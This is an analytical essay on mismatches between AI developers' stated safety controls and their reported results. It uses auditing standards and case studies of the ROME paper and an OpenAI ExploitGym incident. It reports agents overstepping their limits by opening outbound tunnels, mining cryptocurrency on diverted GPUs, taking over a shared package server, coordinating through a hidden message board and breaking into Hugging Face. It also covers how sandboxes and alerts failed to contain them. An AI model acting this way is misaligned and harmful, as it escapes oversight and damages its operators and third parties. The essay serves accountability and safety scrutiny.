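# When technical reports describe safety controls that their own results contradict

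## Safety controls and how technical reports describe them

Companies that build large AI models publish documents describing the safety controls they used, such as closed test environments, blocked network connections and monitors that watch what a model does. Outsiders mostly have to take these descriptions on trust. But sometimes the same developer reports, in the same document or a later one, that a model did something the control should have prevented. When a statement about a control and a reported result cannot both be true as written, this report calls the conflict a mismatch. To judge a mismatch, a reader has to know what kind of document it appears in, how the control works, and how much a single sentence about a control can leave unspecified.

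### The documents and their readers

A technical report is a developer's own account of how it built and tested a model, usually published without outside review. The shorter model card began, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), as a 2018 proposal for a readable document on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. The system card covers the whole product around the model because, as Meta argued, the risk lies in the system and not in the model alone. The names overlap in practice, with OpenAI and Anthropic publishing system cards, Google favouring model cards, and Microsoft calling its equivalent a Transparency Note. The lack of a standard format makes these documents hard to compare, and surveys of model cards have also found gaps in them. Businesses use the cards to decide whether a system suits them and where a person should check its output.

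In a risk report, a newer type of document, a developer argues with evidence that the risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot version, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, now commits the company to one every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Internal specialists draft the report. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it and decide whether the assessment is good enough and how it should affect development and release.

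The way a report describes a control can matter a great deal. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under this policy, Anthropic judged the risk low in each category it examined and concluded that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The protections it listed included internal monitoring and real-time classifier guards, which are separate models that read a conversation as it happens and block dangerous content.

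*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those outside the company who need to verify that promised safeguards exist. Few outsiders get as much access as the independent evaluator METR, whose *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public could not see, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Many people probably learned of it from news items such as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which led with the risk ratings and the company's release plans. Such coverage can easily leave out the report's qualifications about a particular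 control.

### Agents, training and the controls around them

An agent is a model that acts through tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command, often over many steps. The commands run on computers, so they have real effects unless something contains them.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. In each episode, the model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that reads the work. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This also reinforces cheating that raises the score, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training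 on its model Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer.

The main control on what an agent can reach is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Many sandboxes still need some outside connection, if only to the servers where the model runs, and an egress policy sets which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. Anthropic's default policy for cybersecurity tests permits only one connection, to the model's interface. Another developer's policy might permit hundreds of addresses, so readers can't tell from the term "egress policy" alone how restricted a sandbox is.

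"Monitoring" can also refer to different controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate headings for asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, and "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes and classifiers that stop an action. Anthropic later explained that until the summer of 2026 it watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It then added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer could truthfully write "we monitor our evaluations" about either arrangement, though only live monitoring can stop an action.

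Some developers also try to keep the grader from seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble. If the grader scores it too, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and to hide its actual reasoning. Some developers state in their reports that the grader did not see the chain of thought.

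### Four things a control statement can mean

A hypothetical technical report contains the sentence "Our agents train in isolated sandboxes with restricted outbound network access." This sentence can be read in at least four ways, and each reading needs its own evidence.

| Reading | What it claims about the example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The control was designed | Engineers wrote a sandbox template and an egress policy | The template and the policy |
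| It was switched on | The policy was active in the training runs that the report covers | Configuration records from those runs |
| It worked throughout | No forbidden connection got through at any point | Network logs for the whole period, and someone who checked them |
| It would stop a capable agent | An agent that tried hard to get out would fail | Determined attempts to break out, and their results |

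Suppose the developer's infrastructure team wrote a good template in January. It permits connections to two addresses, one of them a server that supplies software packages. In March another team copies the template, opens a third address to fix a bug and forgets to close it. In June somebody drafting the technical report asks how training works, hears about the template, and describes the setup as "isolated" and "restricted". That is an accurate description of the design, but an insurer's analyst reads it and concludes that a misbehaving agent could not have reached the internet. Nobody has lied, but the analyst has treated the existence of a design as evidence that it would withstand an opponent. The conclusion would be unsafe even without the forgotten address, because an agent might find a flaw in the package server and use it to reach the internet.

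Even the strongest of these readings does not imply the others. A sandbox that survived a month of expert attack gives no protection in a run where someone left it off. Logs can also stay clean for a whole year with a weak sandbox if no agent ever tried to leave it.

Developers sometimes state outright that a control is strong against attackers. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 system card that breaking its models' cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It based this claim on red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately tried to defeat the safeguards. This is much better than the invented sentence because a reader can identify the claim and its evidence, and can ask how good the testers were.

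### Design and operation in auditing

Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem when a company hands its payroll to an outside firm and the company's auditors need assurance about controls that the outside firm runs. The international standard for this work, ISAE 3402, which appears in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), provides for two kinds of report. In a type 1 report, an auditor gives an opinion on whether the firm has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as at a specified date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period, and the auditor has to describe the tests and their results. The invented sentence about sandboxes covers at most what a type 1 report covers, but it gives no date and includes no auditor's opinion.

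Security auditors use the same two types. As an example of testing a control's operation, the Cloud Security Alliance describes sampling the employees who left during the review period and confirming that each one's access was revoked. The equivalent for an egress policy would be to sample training runs from the period and check what each sandbox could reach.

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, sets out rules for auditing financial controls in *AS 2201*. The standard ranks tests from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents, and having the auditor repeat the control. Asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control is effective. Testing over a longer period provides more evidence than testing over a shorter one.

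Two smaller provisions also apply well to AI. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working. This is a reason to give one logged escape more weight than several paragraphs of assurance. But a control can count as effective even with some deviations. If a developer reports one failure among many thousands of runs, its sandbox may still be effective, though the developer can no longer claim that it contained every run.

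For computer security more broadly, NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), from the US standards agency, tells assessors to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". These criteria come close to "designed", "switched on" and "worked throughout". Strength against a capable agent fits less neatly into any of these schemes. Financial auditors do consider fraud, including by managers who override controls, but an AI agent is an unusual opponent. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity tests select for persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Sampling past runs can show whether a sandbox has held so far, but not whether it will hold when a more capable model looks for gaps.

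### Where mismatches turn up

A mismatch between a described control and a reported result is easiest to find when both are in the same document. The control may be described in the infrastructure chapter and the contrary result reported in the safety chapter, and different people may have written them. The ROME paper, a technical report on an agent model, contains a mismatch of this kind.

Other mismatches appear between two documents from the same developer. In February 2026, Anthropic listed real-time classifier guards among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. In August, as ai.rud.is noted, it disclosed that the classifiers had been off for part of its traffic for eleven months without its noticing, and it retroactively worsened its risk rating for that category. The Next Web headlined its coverage *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters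 off*. The February report did mention exemptions from the guards for users the company had vetted by hand, but an unnoticed gap is hard to count as one of those exemptions.

Conflicts between a document and an outside finding are harder to establish because the two may concern different things. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that on many occasions "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If the warning is right, it is serious, but it does not yet contradict any particular document. To establish a contradiction, someone would have to identify the model, the dates and the published sentence, and show that they all concern the same control.

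### Why a mismatch need not mean dishonesty

The simplest innocent explanation is that the people who wrote the sentence believed it. Configurations change, and whoever drafts the report does not always hear about it. When Anthropic reviewed its internal evaluations in the summer of 2026, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none of this compromised systems outside the sandbox. It also found that several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to use the chain of thought by accident. In one set of tests, evaluators told the model that it had no internet access when it did, probably by mistake.

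Other cases come from loose wording. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on a single model, originally claimed more than its testing supported. Three days after publication, the company added a correction saying that testers had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Statements that were accurate when written can also become misleading. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may happen to an audit conclusion about an AI system within days or weeks.

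Counting mismatches between a developer's own documents is a poor way to rank developers by honesty, because it favours those that report no failures. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy deviations. Each deviation it reports creates another public mismatch between its documents.

A report can also mislead by emphasis, giving too reassuring a picture overall even if each sentence is defensible. Anthropic had one of its own models, with access to internal messages and code, review a draft of the August report. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and The Next Web notes that Anthropic published this criticism. A reader would need to know what the writers knew at the time to call a mismatch dishonest, and a technical report alone seldom shows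 that.

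## Checking a report against itself: the ROME paper

Anyone can look for mismatches in a technical report without inside access, mostly by copying out its statements about controls and comparing them with its results. It is better to copy the control statements first, because a reader who starts with an alarming result tends to remember those statements as stronger than they were.

1. Copy out every control statement word for word, with its section number. Include the introduction and the infrastructure chapters, where developers often describe controls as product features.
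2. Beside each statement, note its scope (which runs, models and machines), its date and its verb. "Enforces" claims more than "supports", and "intended" describes only a plan.
3. List every result that bears on those controls, wherever it appears. Incident accounts can turn up in footnotes, in appendices or in a chapter on training data.
4. Pair the statements with the results, and mark whether both halves of each pair could be true as written.
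5. For each conflict, write down every explanation that could account for it, including the dull ones and the ones that clear the developer.
6. Look for evidence that fits one explanation better than another. Evidence that fits all of them equally is no help here, however striking it is.
7. Record what stays undecided, and what kind of document or log would decide it.

*Let It Flow*, by Wang (2025) and 89 co-authors, is a good paper to practise on because the safety controls it describes and the result that contradicts them are fewer than ten pages apart. The team, affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, posted the paper on 31 December 2025 and a revised version on 4 January 2026. It presents ROME, an open-source agent model, and the software used to train it. One part of that software, ROCK, creates and manages the sandboxes in which agents run their commands.

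The incident got little public attention for about two months. That changed when Alexander Long, who runs the AI research firm Pluralis, pointed out the passage on X, according to *The AI That Went Rogue*, a news article reposted by MEXC.

### The control statements

The ROME paper claims strong isolation in its introduction and gives the details in section 2.3. Rocklet, a proxy (a program that relays traffic), "governs outbound network access, and enforces egress policies". ROCK also restricts each sandbox's network access with its own policy, "limiting the impact of misbehaving or compromised agents". Each task runs in a separate sandbox, so a crash or damaged file in one does not affect the others. The section also mentions resource guardrails, centralised logging and "permission isolation for untrusted instructions".

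All of these sentences describe ROCK as a product, in the present tense, without giving a date or naming a training run. They support only the weakest of the four things a control statement can mean, that somebody designed the control. "Enforces" suggests a stronger claim, but the team doesn't say what the policies permit.

Much of the isolation in section 2.3 is protection against accidents. The feature is called "Robust Fault isolation", and the examples are an agent that crashes, gets stuck or damages its files. Isolation that keeps a crashed program from taking down other programs may do very little about a program that opens a network connection, which programs ordinarily do. The clause about misbehaving or compromised agents does concern security, but it uses the word "limiting" without saying how far the limits go.

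*Flowsh* (2026), a paper on a command shell for AI agents, is much more specific about its network restriction than the ROME paper. Its sandbox has no direct connection to the outside network, so programs can connect only through a proxy that refuses forbidden addresses. Any program that starts inside the sandbox inherits the same limits. Wang's team does not say whether ROCK's sandboxes have a direct route to the outside network. If they do, Rocklet controls only the traffic that passes through it.

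### The incident and the pairs

The contrary result is in section 3.1.4, "Safety-Aligned Data Composition", among the sections on training data. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions it, so a reader who skips from the abstract to the benchmark tables will miss it.

The team reports that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which is separate from ROCK, flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured egress controls or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times and in several runs.

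The team then compared the alert times with its own training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which an agent was running code, and the model logs showed the agent issuing the commands that caused it. In the most serious case, an agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and used it. The team also reports that an agent diverted GPUs, the processors that run and train models, to cryptocurrency mining. No task prompt included instructions to do either.

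| Control statement in section 2.3 | Result in section 3.1.4 | Could both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Rocklet governs outbound access and enforces egress policies | An agent opened and used a connection to an outside address | Only if the policy permitted the connection, or did not cover that run |
| Per-sandbox network policies limit the impact of misbehaving agents | Agents tried to reach internal resources, and violations recurred in several runs | Yes, since "limit" allows for some impact and the attempts may have failed |
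| ROCK has resource guardrails | An agent used GPU capacity for mining | Perhaps, since the team does not say which resources the guardrails cover |
| ROCK has centralised logging | The first warning came from the cloud firewall | Yes, since keeping logs does not mean that anyone watches them live |

The outside connection is the clearest mismatch. Most readers would take "enforces egress policies" to mean that agents in training could not connect to unapproved addresses, but one did. When throw0101d quoted the incident on the forum Hacker News, another user, parliament32, replied with the sentence about per-sandbox policies and asked how any of it was possible in a sandbox with egress controls.

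Two separate sets of rules may partly explain the contradiction. The alerts concerned the cloud firewall's security policy, while section 2.3 describes ROCK's egress policies. An agent could break the firewall's rules while following ROCK's, if ROCK's were loose enough. The paper's wording also weakens. Section 2.3 uses "enforces" and "restricts", but section 3.1.4 refers to the "intended sandbox" and "the assumed execution boundary". The word "assumed" suggests the team had found that the boundary didn't hold.

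It is less clear how an agent got access to GPUs for mining. The paper describes the training system's GPUs as switching between generating the agents' output and training the model, and the text on ROCK never mentions GPUs inside a sandbox. So either some sandboxes had GPUs, or an agent reached GPUs on machines outside its sandbox. Reaching other machines would be a far more serious failure, and the team does not say whether it happened.

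### Why the traffic could get out

The ROME paper identifies what started the traffic but doesn't explain why the traffic could leave. It presents misconfigured egress controls as an early theory that the team set aside once the evidence pointed to an agent. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can start a connection that a misconfigured control lets through.

At least six explanations are possible. The restriction may not have existed at the time, may not have applied to these runs, or may have contained a mistake. An agent may have got past a restriction that was working. An intruder may have caused the traffic, or the team may have wrongly blamed the agent.

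Both passages could be true if the restriction did not exist at the time of the incident. The paper dates neither the incident nor its description of ROCK, so engineers could have added the per-sandbox policies afterwards, possibly in response to the incident. The team first suspected misconfigured egress controls, which counts slightly against this explanation, since people don't usually suspect such controls in a system that has none. But those controls might have belonged to the cloud account rather than to ROCK.

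A strict policy might not have applied to these runs. The team made practice tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and its agents had to build the software and run its tests. This normally involves downloading packages from many places, so an engineer would have a good reason to give the sandboxes wide access. Because each sandbox has its own policy, a strict policy in one is not evidence that the others were strict.

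A mistake in the configuration is about as plausible. If it was never fixed, the gap would be open all the time, and traffic would appear only when an agent happened to use it. The violations would then recur "with no clear temporal pattern across multiple runs", which is the observation that seems to have moved the team away from this theory. The paper doesn't describe anyone checking the configuration.

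Much of the coverage, such as Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, assumed that the agent had got past a working control. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* described the model as "bypassing internal firewall controls". On Hacker News, someone replied to parliament32 that sandboxes are almost never perfect, which is generally true.

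The paper gives this theory little support. The team writes that a connection of this kind can neutralise filters on incoming traffic, which is a well-known weakness of such filters and the reason operators restrict outgoing traffic as well. To connect outwards, an agent would need to get past the egress policy, and the team describes no method by which it did so. The finished ROME agent also completed only about a quarter of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. A weak agent can still stumble on a flaw over many thousands of attempts, but an egress policy that already allowed the connection would be a simpler explanation.

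The argument that there was no intruder depends on the alerts matching the agents' activity, but a match in time is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team writes that ROCK can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. If anywhere near that many were in use, every alert would coincide with some agent running code. The model logs are much better evidence because they would contain the actual commands.

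Even the logs don't rule out outside influence, because an innocent command can have a harmful effect. An agent might install a package that contains hidden mining software, or follow an instruction planted in a file. The team knows about these dangers, since its later tests for its agents included malicious files and vulnerable dependencies in existing code. It rules out the task prompts as the cause of the incident, but doesn't say whether it checked the files and packages the agents had handled.

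The ROME paper does not identify the machine at the other end of the remote-access connection or give the payment details used for the mining. If these belonged to a known criminal group or an employee, the explanation for the incident would change completely. If the payment details were a meaningless example that the agent had copied from a manual, the team's account would look much stronger.

Users of the prediction site Manifold have considered similar alternatives, including that an attacker steered the agent, that an employee was mining on the side, and that the researchers invented the incident. The original market is weak evidence because it resolves in favor of the team's account unless someone produces significant evidence against it before 2028. Someone at Pangram Labs, which makes a detector for machine-written text, reportedly found that it classified most of the paper as human-written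 but the incident passage as AI-written. People disagree about how far to trust such detectors. Even a correct result would not show that the team made the incident up, because researchers often have a model polish their English, but it would be a reason not to read too much into single words in the passage.

A gap in the restrictions seems more likely than a clever escape. The paper gives little evidence of whether somebody forgot to apply a policy, made a mistake in one, or deliberately chose a loose one.

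### Which model acted

News reports, including The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), named ROME as the agent responsible. Section 3.1.4 of the ROME paper refers only to "the agent", and the evidence on which agent this was is mixed.

Several phrases suggest that the model was in reinforcement learning, which would probably make it ROME or an earlier version of it. The team writes that the behaviour arose "during iterative RL optimization", and it matched the alerts against its reinforcement learning records. But the section is in the chapter on making training data, and it opens with "When rolling out the instances for the trajectory" (a trajectory is the record of an agent's attempt at a task). To collect those records, the team ran several agent programs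 with different models. It says elsewhere that some of its training trajectories came from "strong teacher models", such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B and Anthropic's Claude. The team used the safe examples it made in response in "subsequent post-training", which suggests that at least some of ROME's training was still to come.

The sandbox should have contained any model run inside it, so the results contradict the described controls whichever model was acting. But the lesson about training depends on which model it was. The team concludes that reinforcement learning can produce hazardous behaviour spontaneously. If a finished teacher model was acting, the incident is not evidence of what reinforcement learning did to ROME.

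Claims about the agent's motives have even less evidence behind them. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" but doesn't define the phrase. It could mean that the agent sought money or computing power as a means to some goal, or just that the behaviours occurred while it was using its tools. A widely read online summary stated that the agent had concluded that funds would help it with its task, but the paper contains no such reasoning. Semafor connected the incident to the theory that powerful AIs will seek certain things whatever their mission. That theory may well be sound, but the paper provides no logs or reasoning text to test it against in this case.

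The many retellings of the story don't corroborate it, because they all go back to the same few paragraphs. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary that attributes everything to ROME without a caveat. It looks like official confirmation, but the page carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The page's stated reasons for counting the case as an incident concern other events, including a wrongful-death lawsuit and outages that AI tools caused at Amazon's cloud service.

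### What the team did about it

The remedy in section 3.1.4 is training data. The team consolidated its logs, sorted the problems into three categories (safety and security, controllability, trustworthiness) and collected scenarios for each. It then built a system that plants traps in otherwise ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, a trap might encourage the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team also produced example solutions without the unsafe behaviour and used them in later training.

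The team doesn't report any change to the sandbox, the egress policies or the firewall in the paper, but readers of the news would think it had made one. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that the researchers "added tighter restrictions for the model" and improved its training. Crypto News Australia listed "hardened sandbox environments" among Alibaba's responses. Semafor wrote that ROME "was stopped", which isn't in the paper either.

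These outlets may have had another source, but Axios noted that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions. It seems more likely that they misread the paper. The team writes, in its definition of controllability, that agents should respect boundaries and avoid irreversible operations without permission. A hurried reader could mistake this list of desired behaviour for new restrictions.

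Training data may make an agent less likely to open a connection, but it doesn't close the route the connection took. If the cause was a gap in the egress policy, that gap could still have existed when the paper was published. The team also published no measure of whether the new data worked. The paper's evaluations cover tool use, general agent tasks and command-line work, but not the unsafe behaviours.

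Press accounts also got smaller points wrong. Crypto News Australia dated the training runs to late 2025, though the paper gives no date for them. Live Science wrote that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage", but in the paper it happened during training, and only the first warning came from outside the training curves. Anyone checking the report against itself should take both the described safety control and the result it is compared with from the paper itself.

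### The later statement on X

On 8 March 2026, as the story was spreading, the X account FutureLab2025 posted an explanation. The date comes from the post's ID, which encodes the time of posting. The account's name matches the Taotian Future Living Lab. Alibaba's *ROCK*, the software's documentation, lists the lab as one of the two Alibaba groups that developed ROCK. The matching name is a good reason to think the post came from the team, but it isn't proof.

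According to the post, a model's task was to investigate abnormal processor use on a server as part of a security audit. The model went "off-script" and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. Safety monitoring caught this immediately. Everything took place in a "strictly isolated sandbox", with "zero impact on anything external".

This account of the mining is quite believable. It is consistent with the paper's statement that nobody had asked for a miner. It also fits how the team made its practice tasks, using agents to build each task along with the computer environment it needed. An agent building a task about abnormal processor use would need a server with something suspicious running on it, and might well put a miner there. That is a guess, and it doesn't quite match the post, in which the model was meant to be investigating the problem.

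The rest of the post is difficult to reconcile with the paper. The post does not mention the outside connection. The sandbox was not strictly isolated if an agent could open and use a connection to an outside address, and the traffic got at least as far as the cloud firewall. According to the paper, the mining took GPU capacity away from training and raised costs, which a simulated miner in a closed sandbox should not have done. The word "immediately" is also odd, because the team at first took the alerts for an ordinary security problem and then saw them recur in several runs. The post also says the incident "will be used" as a negative example in future training, although the paper had already described, more than two months earlier, training data made in response to the incident.

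The post may cover only one of several incidents. If so, it could be accurate, but its "zero impact" would not apply to the others, including the outside connection. If it covers everything in section 3.1.4, it contradicts the paper. Where the two conflict, the paper deserves more weight because it is more detailed, came before the publicity, and contains admissions unflattering to the team. The post also makes a stronger claim about the sandbox than anything in section 2.3, without evidence. A reader following the procedure should add "strictly isolated" to the list of control statements and pair it with the outside connection.

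### What the released code can settle

Alibaba has published ROCK as open-source software, but the README for release 1.5.0 doesn't mention an egress policy or its enforcement. It refers to security and "multiple isolation mechanisms" only in general terms. It describes Rocklet as a lightweight proxy that carries actions to the sandbox and "supports external internet service access", whereas in the paper Rocklet restricts outside access. The README's sample code creates a sandbox by choosing a software image, memory and the number of processors, and sets no network rule. For one way of installing ROCK, users have to make sure that the sandbox has network access so it can download what it needs.

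This is weak evidence that ROCK's sandboxes often had open connections. The README leaves many settings to separate configuration documents, and short code samples usually omit optional features.

The README also describes a later version of the software, release 1.5.0, which came out after late March 2026, some three months after the paper. Developers often add, remove and rename features, so this README alone can't show that the software lacked a way to restrict outgoing traffic in December. The statement in section 2.3 should be compared with the README, configuration documents and network code as they stood on 31 December 2025, which a reader can look for in the project's public change history. If the December code could restrict outgoing traffic, the statement described a real feature. Otherwise, it needs another explanation, such as an internal version with more features than the public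 one.

Even with the right version of ROCK, an outsider could not tell what ran inside Alibaba. The team may have used its own version. The policies for each sandbox would be in configuration files that the team had no reason to publish, and the cloud account may have had its own network rules. To find out, an outsider would need the configuration records for the affected runs or an attestation, a type of signed record that a later section covers.

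### What to write down as undecided

The last step of the procedure is to list the open questions, each with the record that would answer it. The list for the ROME paper is long because the team describes the incident vividly but gives hardly any details. For instance, the team mentions a "statistical analysis" of the unsafe behaviour across all its data, but the incident section contains no counts.

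| Open question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which network policy applied to the affected sandboxes? | The policy files and configuration for those runs |
| When did the incidents happen, and did ROCK have its egress policies by then? | The dates of the alerts and ROCK's change history |
| How many alerts, runs and episodes were there? | The results of the team's statistical analysis |
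| Did the firewall block the traffic or only report it? | The firewall's logs |
| Who controlled the outside address, and who would have received the mining income? | The address and the payment details from the logs |
| Which model acted, and on what task? | The model's name and the task prompt for each episode |
| Had the agent handled a malicious file or package? | The full record of the episode, including everything it downloaded |
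| Did anyone change the sandbox afterwards? | Change records for the policies and the firewall |

A company has good reasons not to publish some of these records, such as its firewall logs. But the dates, the counts, the name of the model and one sentence on which policy was in force would reveal very little about how Alibaba trains its models, and they would narrow the possible explanations considerably. The sentence on policy could also replace the general claim in section 2.3, which nobody outside the company can currently check.

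It would be defensible to record that the team described enforced egress policies without saying which runs they covered, and that an agent on its training infrastructure connected to an outside address for reasons the team has not explained. "ROME hacked its way out of a secure sandbox" goes beyond the evidence, because the paper doesn't establish that the agent was ROME, that it hacked anything, or that the sandbox was secure. "Alibaba lied about its sandbox" also goes beyond the evidence.

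## Statements that test environments were isolated, and the incidents of 2026

The ROME paper gives no date for its incident. OpenAI had a more serious failure in July 2026 and in August published an account of it that includes dates. Those dates let a reader ask what people at the company knew when they published each statement about isolation.

Checking a statement this way requires its publication date, the period it describes, and two dates for each relevant event, the day it happened and the day someone at the company noticed it. If nobody had noticed the event when the statement was published, the statement was simply wrong, but if staff had already investigated it, the statement needs more explanation. It also helps to ask what the environment was isolated from, because a sandbox with no internet connection can still share a server with hundreds of other sandboxes.

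Isolation failed in different ways in 2026. In tests that a contractor built for AI companies, the barrier to the internet was missing. At OpenAI, agents got past the barrier. OpenAI had warnings that the barrier was weak but did not change how it described its testing in public.

### OpenAI's descriptions of its test environment

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Agents taking the test reached the internet by exploiting flaws in a shared internal server, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but a stronger research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage.

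OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. In the same post, it wrote that its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment", where the only network access is for installing software packages through an internal server. To OpenAI's credit, the sentence includes this exception, and the agents escaped through that server. But "highly isolated" is an odd description of an environment that agents had just escaped. The phrase gives no measure of isolation, so it is hard to disprove or learn from.

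A week later OpenAI added a more careful statement to the post, saying that the environment "did not provide the models with direct Internet access". Going by the published record, this is true, but only because of the word "direct", since the agents had an indirect route.

The technical report of 26 August has a section headed "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". Under that heading, OpenAI describes only an "intended approach" and what the system "was designed to" do, and explains that the rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. Some workloads could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. This is good evidence that engineers designed an isolated environment, but it doesn't show that the environment was secure. The heading also conflicts with one a few lines below it in the table of contents, which concerns the package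 server, Artifactory: "Agents compromised Artifactory, leading to an outage in early July".

The sandboxes were not well isolated from each other either. OpenAI describes "isolated, per-run container environments", but many of them shared a login to one package server, where agents left notes for one another from May onwards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside reviewers counted 1,200 agents on this improvised message board.

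### The timeline

The events below come from OpenAI's August report, with the dates of its system cards added.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed, did or published |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed | OpenAI reports no alert |
| By 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw disallowed internet access |
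| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server | OpenAI published the preview system card for GPT-5.6 |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought the server down | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
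| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 9 July | An agent ran into the outbound network controls and got round them | OpenAI published the full system card |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents took over more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert started an investigation |
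| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, stopped ExploitGym and went public |

The entry for 9 July is the best evidence that OpenAI had a real barrier. Its network controls blocked a capable agent's attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent then got around them by going through the package server.

After the alert of 27 June, responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the staff may have expected any test of hacking skill to set off security alerts. That expectation would be correct, but it makes such alerts dangerously easy to dismiss.

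OpenAI also writes that in early July the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but both statements can be true if the finding never got from the on-call staff to their leaders. In that case, it may not have reached the people writing the system card either.

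The response on 5 July was more serious. Staff took the server offline, stopped giving new workloads the shared login, blocked the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the server's developer. Evaluations resumed two days later, but the agents could still reach a package server, and within a day agents were on the internet again. An alert exposed them eleven days after that.

In the July post, OpenAI also wrote, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The alert of 19 July did come from an internal tool, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at the time nobody connected it with Hugging Face, which had disclosed the intrusion three days earlier. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacting the company. The sentence is defensible, and the post credits Hugging Face with stopping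 the attack on its own systems. However, the post does not mention that OpenAI had investigated related alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI called the findings preliminary, so the people who wrote the post may not have known about those alerts yet.

### The GPT-5.6 system card

Customers choosing a model are more likely to read its system card than a report on a security incident. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June for a limited release to selected partners, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July for the general release.

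The card gives very little detail about where the cybersecurity tests ran. OpenAI writes that the agent in ExploitGym attacks "a restricted remote target", and it mentions "a sandbox environment" for another benchmark, CVE-Bench. In a set of hacking challenges, the model works on a Linux machine with common attack tools. These descriptions don't cover what the machines could connect to, so the incident doesn't contradict them.

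The card presents ExploitGym results but does not mention that agents were getting disallowed internet access, or that agents in an ExploitGym run had taken over a server. An internal team had known about the internet access for about a month by 26 June, and responders also knew about the server takeover by 9 July.

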